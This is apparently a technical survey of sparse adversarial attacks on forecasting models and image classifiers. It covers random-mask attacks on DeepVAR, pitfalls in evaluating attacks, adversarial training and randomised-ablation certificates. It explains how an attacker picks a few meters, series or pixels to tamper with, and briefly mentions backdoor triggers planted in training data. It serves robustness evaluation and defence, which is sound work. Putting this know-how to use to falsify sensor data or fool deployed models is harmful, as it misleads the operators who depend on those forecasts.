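The expected number of changed rows is at most the sum of the rᵢ. To bound that sum, Liu and colleagues use the fact that Σ√γᵢ is at most √d · √Σγᵢ. This is a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that Σaᵢbᵢ ≤ √Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ², with aᵢ = √γᵢ and bᵢ = 1. Therefore

E[s(δ)] ≤ Σrᵢ = (κ/√d) · Σ√γᵢ / √Σγᵢ ≤ κ.

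The sum equals κ only when all the weights are equal, in which case every rᵢ is κ/d.

This bound limits the average number of changed rows, but a single draw can exceed it. With ten series, equal weights and κ = 5, each of the nine series that the attacker may touch has a 0.5 probability of being changed. The average is 4.5 rows, but 130 of the 512 equally likely combinations contain more than five, so about 25% of draws break the limit. With κ = 1, about 23% of draws change two or more series and 39% change none. An attacker who can tamper with only five electricity meters can't carry out a draw that changes seven, even if the next draw changes only three.

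Liu and colleagues suggest a repair based on Markov's inequality, which implies that a nonnegative quantity with mean μ exceeds μ/c with probability at most c. Replacing κ with cκ in the formula for rᵢ keeps the mean number of changed rows to at most cκ, so at least a fraction 1 − c of the draws stay within κ rows. But guaranteeing that 95% of draws stay within five rows this way requires c = 0.05, which lowers the average to a quarter of a row. With equal weights, about 80% of draws then change no rows.

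Markov's inequality gives such a loose bound because it uses only the mean. Since the switches are independent, we can calculate the exact probabilities instead. With nine candidate rows, we can switch each one on with probability 0.34, which selects about three rows on average, and still have fewer than 5% of draws select more than five rows.

The attack can also avoid violations altogether by drawing rows with the method from the section on convex relaxation, which places switches end to end as intervals on a line and turns on those hit by evenly spaced marks. No draw then changes more than κ rows, and every rᵢ stays the same provided none exceeds 1. The switches are no longer independent, but the attack doesn't need them to be.

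### What the formula for the probabilities rules out

Squaring the formula for rᵢ and summing over i gives Σrᵢ² = κ²/d, whatever the weights. An attack that always altered the same κ series would have Σrᵢ² = κ, so the formula can't represent such an attack unless κ = d. With ten series and κ = 1, no rᵢ can exceed 0.32, so even an attack that has found the best series to alter leaves it unchanged in about two draws out of three. With κ = 5 and the weight shared equally among the best five series, each is altered with probability 0.71, and all five are altered together in only 18% of draws.

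When κ is greater than √d, the formula can also give a probability above 1. The largest possible rᵢ is κ/√d, which is 1.58 for ten series and κ = 5. In that case, rᵢ exceeds 1 when one series holds more than 40% of the total weight. With κ = 9, a share of 12.4% is enough. Φ⁻¹ is undefined above 1, so an implementation needs to cap rᵢ at 1, which preserves the bound on the average.

The weights are also difficult to learn. Liu and colleagues describe the attack as fully differentiable, which is true of the Gaussian's mean and spread. But the on/off switch is a binary mask, so the gradient that passes through it to γ is zero, as with the masks discussed earlier. An attack that relied on this gradient alone would learn how to perturb each series but never which series to perturb. Weights that started equal would stay equal, and rᵢ would never rise above 1.

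The average of F does depend smoothly on rᵢ, though. Holding everything else fixed, it equals

rᵢ · (average F with row i on) + (1 − rᵢ) · (average F with row i off),

and its slope is the difference between the two averages. The attack could estimate this slope by evaluating the same draw with the row on and off. An artificial derivative like the one in Sparse-PGD would be cheaper but less accurate.

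The random attack may also exceed the magnitude cap η. Its Gaussian values have no upper limit, and the algorithm that Liu and colleagues print for it does not clip them to η. Clipping each draw would be enough to enforce the cap. If the implementation also omits clipping, the two attacks face different caps, and comparing them at the same κ favours the random one.

Randomness alone can't make an attack on a fixed model more damaging, because the average of F over a set of allowed perturbations is never lower than F at the best of them. If a random attack beats a deterministic one under the same limits, the deterministic one must have missed a better perturbation. Liu and colleagues also argue that random perturbations are harder to detect, but the forecast errors in their tables don't measure detectability.

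### The experiments

Liu and colleagues ran both attacks on DeepVAR, a recurrent neural network that forecasts several series jointly, using four datasets, including Electricity and Taxi. Electricity contains the hourly consumption of 370 customers, and Taxi contains the number of rides from 1,214 New York locations in each half-hour. For both datasets, the model forecast ten series. On Electricity, it read four days of data and predicted the next day, and the attacker targeted the forecast for the first series in the final hour.

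The false value was half or double the model's unattacked forecast, and Liu and colleagues report the larger of the resulting errors. They set η = 0.5 relative to the original values, so the attacker may raise or lower any past reading of a chosen customer by up to 50%. A customer whose recorded use suddenly halves might well attract attention, although the paper describes sparse attacks as hard to perceive.

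Liu and colleagues measure error with the weighted quantile loss, which compares the forecast distribution with the actual outcome. The α-quantile of a forecast is the value that the outcome will fall below with probability α, according to the model. For an outcome x and an α-quantile q, the loss is 2α(x − q)/x if the outcome is above the quantile, and 2(1 − α)(q − x)/x if it is below. When the outcome is 100, a 0.9-quantile of 80 gives a loss of 0.36, while one of 120 gives only 0.04. They average the loss over α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. If a model put all its probability on a single number, this average would equal the size of its error divided by the outcome, so a loss of 0.285 is comparable to missing by 28.5%.

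The table gives the loss for DeepVAR without any defence.

| κ | Electricity, deterministic | Electricity, random | Taxi, deterministic | Taxi, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.285 ± 0.083 | 0.291 ± 0.075 | 0.632 ± 0.111 | 0.633 ± 0.115 |
| 1 | 0.341 ± 0.095 | 0.436 ± 0.130 | 0.640 ± 0.109 | 0.697 ± 0.115 |
| 3 | 0.456 ± 0.134 | 0.725 ± 0.243 | 0.743 ± 0.130 | 0.695 ± 0.116 |
| 5 | 0.577 ± 0.177 | 0.914 ± 0.324 | 0.899 ± 0.184 | 0.808 ± 0.153 |
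| 7 | 0.669 ± 0.213 | 0.999 ± 0.351 | 1.041 ± 0.238 | 0.933 ± 0.209 |
| 9 | 0.828 ± 0.285 | 1.032 ± 0.371 | 1.137 ± 0.277 | 1.047 ± 0.246 |

On the Electricity dataset, the deterministic attack raised the loss by 20% when it perturbed one other customer's series and doubled it when it perturbed five. The random attack with κ = 5 tripled the loss. Neither attack changed the target's own history, so the model had evidently learned to rely heavily on the other series.

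Liu and colleagues don't define the figures after the ± signs, so the smaller effects are hard to judge. The rise of 0.056 at κ = 1 is less than the spread of 0.083 in the unattacked loss. The rise could still be consistent across test cases if the spread comes mainly from some cases being harder to forecast than others. The change in loss for each case would show whether it is consistent. The two unattacked results for the same model on Electricity differ by 0.006, which gives a rough idea of the noise between runs.

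The last row of the table helps explain why the random attack did better on Electricity. Only nine series are available, so at κ = 9 both attacks can change all of them and the row limit has no effect. The random attack still reached 1.032, compared with 0.828 for the deterministic attack. Unless that gap is noise, it must come from the values of the changes, since neither a better choice of series nor draws that break the row limit could explain it. The random attack may have benefited from keeping the target series at zero while it learned, or from changes larger than the cap. The deterministic attack may also have stopped too early.

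On Taxi, the random attack was stronger at κ = 1 and weaker from κ = 3 upwards. Neither attack is reliably stronger, so an evaluator should run both on every input, truncate and clip the random draws to the same limits, and keep the more damaging result.

The tables also include a "full attack", presumably on all ten series including the target. It raised the loss to 1.016 on Electricity under the deterministic method, so attacking only the nine other series produced about three quarters of the full attack's increase. On Taxi, the full attack reached 1.123, slightly less than the 1.137 for nine series. Adding a series can lower the loss because the attack doesn't directly maximise the loss in the table, as an ideal attack would.

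### When an attack improves the forecast

On Traffic, the deterministic attack slightly lowered DeepVAR's loss at κ = 1 and κ = 3. This can happen even if the attack works as intended, because F measures the distance from the average forecast to a false value, while the weighted quantile loss measures how well the whole forecast distribution fits the truth. Suppose the outcome is 100, the model predicts 130 and the attacker aims for half of that, 65. Pulling the forecast down to 110 brings it closer to the attacker's target, but also cuts the model's error from 30 to 10. The error exceeds 30 only once the forecast drops below 70.

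An evaluation should therefore report both F and the loss before and after the attack. If F hardly changes, the attack has failed. If F falls but the loss doesn't rise, the attack has moved the forecast, but the false value was a poor choice for causing damage.

Liu and colleagues also attacked Informer, a model that outputs single predictions instead of distributions, on Traffic. The targets were two series at the last two of 24 forecast steps. The mean squared error was 0.0552 without an attack, 0.0554 at κ = 1, 0.106 at κ = 3 and 1.31 at κ = 9. The one-row attack also had no harmful effect on a 168-step forecast, where the error went from 0.359 to 0.357. Informer may be insensitive to any single series. Truncation could also explain the result, since it is at its worst at κ = 1, when the attack discards every row except one and never adjusts the row it keeps.

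In another test, an attack designed for single-series forecasters raised the weighted quantile loss from 0.288 to 0.322, while one designed for multivariate models raised it to 0.390. An evaluator who reuses a single-series attack could therefore miss much of the risk.

### Trying every set of series

Nine candidate series give 9 ways to choose one, 84 to choose three, 126 to choose five and 36 to choose seven. An evaluator can run PGD separately for each choice, with the perturbation to all other series held at zero, and keep the perturbation with the lowest F. The evaluator can skip smaller sets, because an attack on five series can leave some of them unchanged. The runs are independent, so a computer can do many at once.

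If this search found that the best of the 126 sets raised the loss on Electricity well above 0.577, the published attack would have understated the model's weakness at κ = 5. Otherwise, its rows were probably adequate, though PGD could still have found poor values for them. If Informer also forecasts ten series, testing whether a one-row attack works on it would take at most nine PGD runs per input.

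F is noisy because it is estimated from a limited number of sampled forecasts, so the lowest of 126 estimates is likely to be low partly by luck. The evaluator can largely remove this bias by drawing new forecasts for the best few perturbations and using the new forecasts to choose among them.

For a forecaster of all 370 Electricity customers, the search would be practical only at very small κ, but results on ten series would still help test faster methods. If a method often picks the wrong five series out of nine, we have little reason to trust its choice out of 369.

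### The defences

Liu and colleagues tested three defences. Data augmentation trains the model on inputs with random noise. Randomised smoothing also adds noise at prediction time and combines the forecasts from many noisy copies of the input. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) applied this method to single series, and Liu and colleagues extended it to several. Mini-max training trains the forecaster against a random-mask attack that keeps adapting to it. The table shows the weighted quantile loss on the Electricity dataset.

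| Attack | No defence | Augmentation | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, κ = 1 | 0.341 | 0.295 | 0.283 | 0.299 |
| Deterministic, κ = 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Random, κ = 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| Random, κ = 5 | 0.914 | 0.842 | 0.928 | 0.527 |
| Random, κ = 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

Mini-max training helped most when the attacker could change many series. But under the random attack with κ = 1, all three defended models had larger errors than the undefended one. On Informer, mini-max training raised the error at κ = 9 from 1.31 to 2.18, while smoothing lowered it to 0.81.

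Some of the results for the mini-max model probably reflect a weak attack. The random attack produced a loss of 0.808 at κ = 3 but only 0.527 at κ = 5, even though any perturbation of three series is also allowed at κ = 5. An evaluator could reuse the three-series attack at κ = 5 and report a loss of at least 0.808, provided the attack's draws obeyed the limits.

Smoothing can also provide a certificate, but the usual one for Gaussian noise depends on the perturbation's Euclidean length, not on how many rows it changes. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a perturbation of length σ can raise a forecast probability from 50% to at most 84%, and one of length 3σ can raise it to at most 99.9%. Changing one series by 50% at all 96 past steps affects only one row but gives a relative length of 0.5 × √96, or about 4.9. Liu and colleagues used noise of 10%, so this perturbation is 49σ long, far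 too long for the certificate to give any useful protection.

### Later attacks on forecasters

There is still little research on sparse attacks against forecasters. In December 2025, *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* described attacks on forecasting models as less explored than attacks on time-series classifiers. Its detector mainly targets perturbations that spread over the whole input. But its account of energy systems also fits an attacker who controls a few series, because forecasts often use data from smart meters and other outside sources, and weaknesses in deployed solar and battery inverters have let attackers falsify the inverters' measurements.

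The n-Values Time Series Attack (nVITA) is a sparse attack that limits how many individual values change and doesn't need access to the model's parameters. It suits an attacker who can alter a few readings better than one who controls a whole meter. *BackTime* (2024) plants a few hidden triggers in the training data of multivariate forecasters. This backdoor attack trains the model to produce the forecast the attacker wants when a trigger appears. A robustness test that only changes a limited number of input rows doesn't cover this threat, because the attacker altered the model before the test began.

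## Judging the result: is the attack weak or the model robust?

If an attack fools the model by changing ten rows, we know that ten rows are enough for that input. We learn very little from a failed attack, because it may have missed the right rows or the best values for them. A measured robust accuracy of 60% could therefore mean that 60% of the inputs withstand every attack on ten rows, or that a better attack would succeed on all of them. Checking the attack for faults and running other attacks may lower the measured figure, but only a certificate can prove a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

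### Checking a single attack

The first check is to count the rows that differ between the original input and the altered input in the form the model will receive, such as an image saved in whole colour levels. This catches masks with too many nonzero switches and random draws that exceed the limit. Normalising an image and converting it back can leave a difference of 0.00000001 in every pixel, so the count needs a tolerance well below one colour level. The evaluator should also run the model again on the saved input, since rounding can make a successful attack fail.

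Next, the evaluator should raise κ. Every perturbation of ten rows is also allowed when the limit is twenty, so a good attack never does worse at the higher limit. This must hold for each input, on the objective the attack optimises. Other measures of damage, such as a forecast's error, can fall even when the attack works as intended. If the objective gets worse, the search has failed at the higher limit. A simple fix is to start each run from the best perturbation found at the previous, lower limit.

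With κ equal to the number of rows, the limit has no effect, so the attack should do as much damage as a dense attack under the same cap. If an image attack has no cap either, it should succeed on every image, because it could replace the whole picture with one from another class. In the σ-zero tests of Cinà and colleagues, two attacks failed this check on a robust CIFAR-10 model. With no limit on the number of colour values they could change, SparseFool succeeded on 56.4% of images and an attack called BB on 14.7%. BB often failed to find a starting point and stopped early. When it started from an image that the model already misclassified, it succeeded every time. The fault also affected results at small limits. With 24 colour values, BB succeeded on 13.3% of images from its usual start and on 66.0% when it started from a misclassified image.

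At κ = 1 or 2, the evaluator can test every support and compare the attack with the best one. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 single pixels and 523,776 pairs. At a hundredth of a second per support, the single pixels take about ten seconds per image and the pairs about an hour and a half, which is practical for a few dozen images. Suppose enumeration finds a successful pair on 40 of 50 images and the attack finds one on 25. The attack has missed at least 15 images that changing two pixels can break. It may miss fewer at κ = 10, where many more supports could work, but its failures there are hard to trust as evidence of robustness. Testing pairs is worth the extra time because testing single pixels can't show whether the attack handles interactions between pixels.

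The evaluator should also re-optimise the values on the support that the attack found. If this makes the attack noticeably stronger, the original run stopped too early, and the evaluator should report the improved result.

Some attacks fail because of how they are implemented. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in published attacks, and different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results. Many implementations also return the last perturbation they tried instead of the best one. AttackBench avoids this by monitoring every call to the model and keeping the best perturbation, and an evaluator can do the same.

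### When a black-box attack does better

A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. If a black-box attack succeeds more often, the white-box attack must be using its access to the model poorly. The gradients may be misleading, or the attack may be using good gradients badly.

A second white-box attack helps tell these apart. On the robust CIFAR-10 model where BB failed, with a limit of 24 colour values, the random search Sparse-RS succeeded on 72.5% of images and PGD₀ on 38.2%. But σ-zero, which also uses gradients, succeeded on 77.1%, so the gradients were evidently useful and the weakness was in PGD₀.

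Sparse-RS fools CIFAR-10 models trained against Sparse-PGD far more often than Sparse-PGD does. On one such model, Zhong and Liu found PGD₀ and SAIF weaker still. With a limit of 20 pixels, the model's accuracy was 86.1% under PGD₀ and 84.9% under SAIF, compared with 61.8% under Sparse-RS. When several different gradient attacks all do so much worse than a random search, the gradients are probably misleading, which Zhong and Liu call gradient masking. They attribute it to the non-convex pixel limit, because projecting a perturbation to meet that limit often moves it far from the direction of the gradient.

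If random search beats the gradient attack by only a small gap at a low row limit, that is weaker evidence that the gradients are unsound. Random search has fewer supports to explore there, so it can do better even if the gradients are sound.

### Combining attacks

Different attacks often succeed on different inputs, so the evaluator should run several and count an input as broken if any succeeds. Zhong and Liu tested a traffic-sign classifier trained against Sparse-PGD, allowing changes to 600 of 50,176 pixels. Its accuracy was 88.4% under Sparse-RS, and 88.6% and 96.2% under the two versions of Sparse-PGD. Under sparse-AutoAttack, which combines all three, it was 85.4%. Relying on the strongest single attack would have overstated robust accuracy by three percentage points.

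Combining attacks takes less time if each one receives only the inputs that the previous ones failed to break. Sparse-AutoAttack works this way, with up to 10,000 iterations per attack. It took 148 minutes to test 1,000 images on the CIFAR-10 model with misleading gradients. On a model that is easy to fool, the first attack would break most of the images, leaving few for the others.

A general attack suite can still be weaker than an attack designed for one kind of row. Zhong and Liu also tested attacks that change one 14-by-14 patch on images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A model trained against scattered pixel changes kept 14.6% accuracy under a patch version of sparse-AutoAttack, but only 10.2% under LOAP, an older attack that moves a single patch around the image. When the rows are patches, time series or graph nodes, an evaluation should therefore include at least one attack designed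 for that kind of row.

AttackBench does the same for minimum counts. For each input, it keeps the smallest perturbation that any of its attacks found, then scores each attack by how close it comes to this combined result. Suppose the smallest known row counts for four images are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the attack being scored needs 2, 2, 4 and 6. The combined result breaks every image by κ = 4, so the score caps the attack's 6 at 4. The average is then 2.5 for the combined result and 3 for the attack. The score is the ratio of their distances below 4, which is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 0.67. An attack that matches the best known count on every image scores 1.

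AttackBench has tested over 100 implementations of 20 attacks. Cinà and colleagues, who introduced σ-zero, report that it clearly beat all the other attacks on the number of changed values and came close to the combined result. That ranking is not independent, since several people worked on both AttackBench and σ-zero. The benchmark also covers only gradient-based attacks, and σ-zero's comparisons count colour values instead of pixels. An attack with a score near 1 is about as good as the best ones tested, but they could all have missed the same smaller perturbation.

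### Comparisons that mislead

Robust accuracies for pixel limits and colour-value limits can be related, even though they describe different attackers. With three colour values per pixel, an attacker who may change 24 values can make any change open to an attacker limited to 8 pixels. An attacker who may change 24 pixels can in turn make any change open to the attacker limited to 24 values. The true robust accuracy for 24 values therefore lies between those for 24 pixels and 8 pixels. Measured accuracies may fall outside this range, because each comes from an imperfect attack.

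The ranking of attacks can also depend on whether they are compared by the median number of rows changed or by success rate at a fixed row limit. On one MNIST model, Cinà and colleagues found that BB-adv, the version of BB with the better start, changed a median of 19 pixels, while FMN changed 29. With a limit of 24 pixels, BB-adv succeeded on 67.1% of images and FMN on 35.9%. With a limit of 50, FMN did slightly better, succeeding on 93.7% against 91.2% for BB-adv. Comparing success rates over a range of limits is better. An attack that minimises the number of changed rows gives all these rates in one run, while an attack with a fixed limit needs a separate run for each.

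Two attacks can run for the same number of iterations but do different amounts of work, because a gradient step runs the model backward as well as forward. In the σ-zero comparison, the gradient attacks had 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS, which only runs the model forward, had 2,000, so each could make up to 2,000 passes. AttackBench also counts passes, including those used for restarts or for tuning the attack's settings.

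Giving attacks equal budgets is fair for comparing their efficiency, but measuring robustness requires running each attack until it stops improving. Croce and colleagues recommend at least 2,000 evaluations for Sparse-RS, and Zhong and Liu found that it was still improving at 10,000. A sensible approach is to keep doubling the budget until another doubling barely lowers robust accuracy.

Averaging the number of changed rows over a dataset can hide large differences between images. An attack that changes 2% of the pixels in half of the images and 18% in the rest averages 10%, but it exceeds a 10% limit on half of the images. The random mask in the forecasting attack has a similar flaw, since it limits only the average over its draws.

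Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much this matters for generator attacks, which train a neural network to produce a sparse perturbation for any image in one pass. A weighted term in the training objective discourages changing many pixels, but nothing limits the number changed in a particular image. Song and Jung trained two such attacks, GPG and TSAA, against one ImageNet model and tested the perturbations on ten others. They also tested a modified version of each attack that adjusts the weight after every pass through the training data, based on how many pixels the generator changes. The table gives success rates averaged over the ten models.

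| Attack | Average share of pixels changed | Success, any number of pixels | Success within 10% of pixels per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPG | 11.7% | 21.0% | 8.0% |
| TSAA | 10.9% | 16.4% | 6.4% |
| PGD₀ | 10.0% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected gradient | 10.0% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| GPG with adjusted weight | 10.8% | 27.8% | 13.7% |
| TSAA with adjusted weight | 10.0% | 26.7% | 15.7% |

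GPG and TSAA look stronger than PGD₀ and Sparse-PGD until the pixel limit applies to each image. More than 60% of the perturbations from GPG and TSAA then exceed the limit and count as failures. With an adjusted weight, both generator attacks outperform the other two again, although the weight still controls only the average number of pixels changed. Some of the failed perturbations might have worked with fewer pixels, so the last column may understate what the generators could achieve if their output were truncated and re-optimised.

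### Models trained to resist sparse attacks

Adversarial training attacks each batch of training inputs and then trains the model on the altered versions. For sparse attacks, it has worked well only recently. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) reported in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* that adversarial training failed on its own. They combined it with a change to the network's first layer. Each unit in that layer normally multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. In the modified layer, each unit drops the k largest and k smallest products before adding, so a few extreme values have much less influence on the sum. For two classes of normally distributed data, they proved that a linear classifier with this change is close to the best possible when it has very many inputs.

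Their training examples came from Sparse-RS, which needs many evaluations per input. Zhong and Liu also got poor results when they trained with only 20 iterations of Sparse-RS, but 20 iterations of Sparse-PGD worked much better. Letting the attack change more pixels during training than in the test, for example 120 instead of 20, helped.

Even 20 attack iterations make training slow, but cutting them to one can fail completely. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained a CIFAR-10 model with one-step Sparse-PGD and a limit of 20 pixels. The model classified 77.5% of clean images correctly and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, but 0.0% under sparse-AutoAttack. It had apparently learned to recognise the one-step attack's changes instead of resisting sparse changes in general. Shrinking those changes never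 brought accuracy below 69.1%, and sparse-AutoAttack's perturbations were very different from the one-step attack's. Zhong and colleagues therefore attribute the failure more to the one-step attack's choice of pixels than to the size of its changes.

Zhong and colleagues also argue that the training problem is unusually rough. Adversarial training adjusts the model's parameters using the gradient of the loss on the worst perturbation. With a row limit, a slight change in the parameters can move the worst perturbation to a different set of pixels, which makes the gradient jump. They derive a bound on this jump that grows with the distance between the old and new perturbations. That distance can be much larger under common pixel limits than under common limits on the size of a dense perturbation.

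The remedy smooths the loss in two ways. Soft labels replace a target such as "certainly a cat" with probabilities spread over several classes, which limits how sharply the loss can change. A trade-off loss mixes the loss on attacked images with the loss on clean ones, so jumps in the attacked-image loss have less effect on the total. In one-step training, the trade-off loss alone gave a robust accuracy of 2.6%, and soft labels alone gave 29.3%. Combining both with random noise on the training images gave 63.0%.

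The table compares the accuracy (in per cent) of CIFAR-10 models under a limit of 20 pixels. TRADES, a training method, already uses a trade-off loss and takes the model's predictions on clean images as soft labels. "Extra smoothing" adds soft labels from earlier predictions and random noise.

| Training | No attack | Better Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
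| 20 steps | 84.5 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 | 5 h 16 min |
| 20 steps, TRADES | 89.8 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 5 h 30 min |
| 20 steps, TRADES, extra smoothing | 82.2 | 72.2 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 5 h 22 min |
| One step, TRADES, extra smoothing | 82.5 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 63.0 | 50 min |

For the first two models, the suite's result comes almost entirely from Sparse-RS, so a better random search could lower it. On the last model, the gradient attack comes within two points of Sparse-RS. This suggests that smoothing also made the gradients less misleading, which gives us more reason to trust the 63.0%. But this model's accuracy on clean images is about seven points lower than with TRADES alone.

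On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, training with 20 steps gave 86.2% accuracy on clean images and 61.2% under sparse-AutoAttack with a limit of 200 pixels. This training took 325 hours on one graphics processor, while one-step training with smoothing took 44 hours.

Robustness to one kind of row carries over only partly to another. The TRADES model in the second line of the table kept 61.7% accuracy when an attacker could change 20 scattered pixels. According to Zhong and Liu, it kept 46.7% when the attacker could change two 3-by-3 patches (18 pixels) and 26.7% when the attacker could change one 5-by-5 patch. Models trained against those patches kept 72.3% and 55.9%, respectively. The rows used in training therefore need to match the attacker the model is likely to face.

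### Certificates from randomised ablation

A stronger attack could lower any of these robust accuracies. Randomised ablation instead provides a lower bound on robust accuracy for the classifier it builds. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, start with a base classifier trained to work from a few rows. To classify an input with d rows, the method keeps h of them at random and replaces the rest with a symbol for "missing". The base classifier then predicts a label. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier would predict most often over all possible selections of h rows.

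Suppose an attacker changes κ rows. If the selection leaves all of them out, the base classifier sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack, so its vote can't change. The probability of this is

C(d − κ, h) / C(d, h),

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h items from n. For d = 100, h = 10 and κ = 3, it equals

(90/100) · (89/99) · (88/98) ≈ 0.727.

The attack can therefore affect at most a share Δ = 0.273 of the votes. A label with a share above 0.774 before the attack still has more than half afterwards, so it wins. This certifies the answer against every attack on three rows. The argument doesn't depend on which rows the attacker chooses or what values they put there, so it avoids the NP-hard search.

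Counting the votes for every selection is impossible, since there are about 1.7×10¹³ ways to choose 10 rows from 100. Levine and Feizi use 1,000 random selections to identify the leading label and another 10,000 to estimate its share of the votes. In the example, the label needs about 78.1% of the sampled votes to be certified with 95% confidence, rather than 77.4%, to allow for sampling error.

Even a unanimous vote has its limits. With 10 rows kept out of 100, an attack on six rows can affect 47.8% of the votes, but an attack on seven can affect 53.3%, so no certificate can extend beyond six. Keeping fewer rows raises this ceiling but gives the base classifier less to work with. On MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, Levine and Feizi found the best balance at 40 to 45 pixels:

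| Pixels kept | Accuracy without attack | Median certified number of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | None |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

The median includes misclassified images, which have no certificate. On CIFAR-10, keeping 75 pixels gave a median of 7 pixels and an accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 93.0% for an ordinary network. On 400 ImageNet images, keeping 1,000 pixels gave a median of 16 pixels and an accuracy of 61.0%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network. Another smoothing method from the same year, which replaced pixels with random values instead of marking them as missing, had a median of only one colour value on ImageNet. A colour value is only part of a pixel, so the difference is larger than 16 to 1.

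A certificate gives a lower bound on the true minimum, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. For the MNIST classifier that kept 45 pixels, the median certificate was 8, while the best attack tested needed a median of 31 pixels on a sample of 275 images. The typical minimum is probably between 9 and 31. The gap may exist because the attack was too weak or the certificate too loose.

*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the certificate by comparing the leading label's share of the votes with the runner-up's. An attack can take at most Δ from the first and add at most Δ to the second, so the answer is safe if the gap exceeds 2Δ, which is 0.547 in the example. A label with 70% of the votes therefore has a certificate if no other label has more than 10%, even though 70% is below the simpler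 threshold of 77.4%. Estimating several labels' shares at once adds some sampling error, so this version isn't always better in practice.

Jia and colleagues also sharpen the condition slightly, using the fact that each share is a whole number of selections divided by the total. They prove that the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger row count. For any larger count, some base classifier with the same shares would let an attacker change the answer or force a tie. Any stronger certificate for this method must use more information about the base classifier.

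The bound also extends to systems that return several labels. To push the correct label out of the top three, an attacker has to raise three other labels to its level, and the votes that the attack can influence must be split among those three. On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues certified that the correct label stayed in the top three for 69.2% of images when an attacker could change any five pixels. Converting an earlier certificate for Euclidean length into a pixel count gave only 9.0%.

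Beliaev and colleagues write that ablation's guarantees vanish as the cap on each change is relaxed. This conflicts with the proof, which places no limit on the values in the changed rows. The certificate therefore applies to a hijacked sensor that can report anything. However, the operator must use the smoothed classifier, which may run the base classifier thousands of times per answer, and the certificate does not cover the original network.

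Ablation is less useful when there are few rows. If there are ten sensors and each vote uses three, an attack on two sensors can affect 53% of the votes, so robustness to that attack can't be certified. Certification becomes possible if each vote uses two sensors, but the leading label then has to be more than 75.6 percentage points ahead of the runner-up, even though each vote is based on only two sensors.
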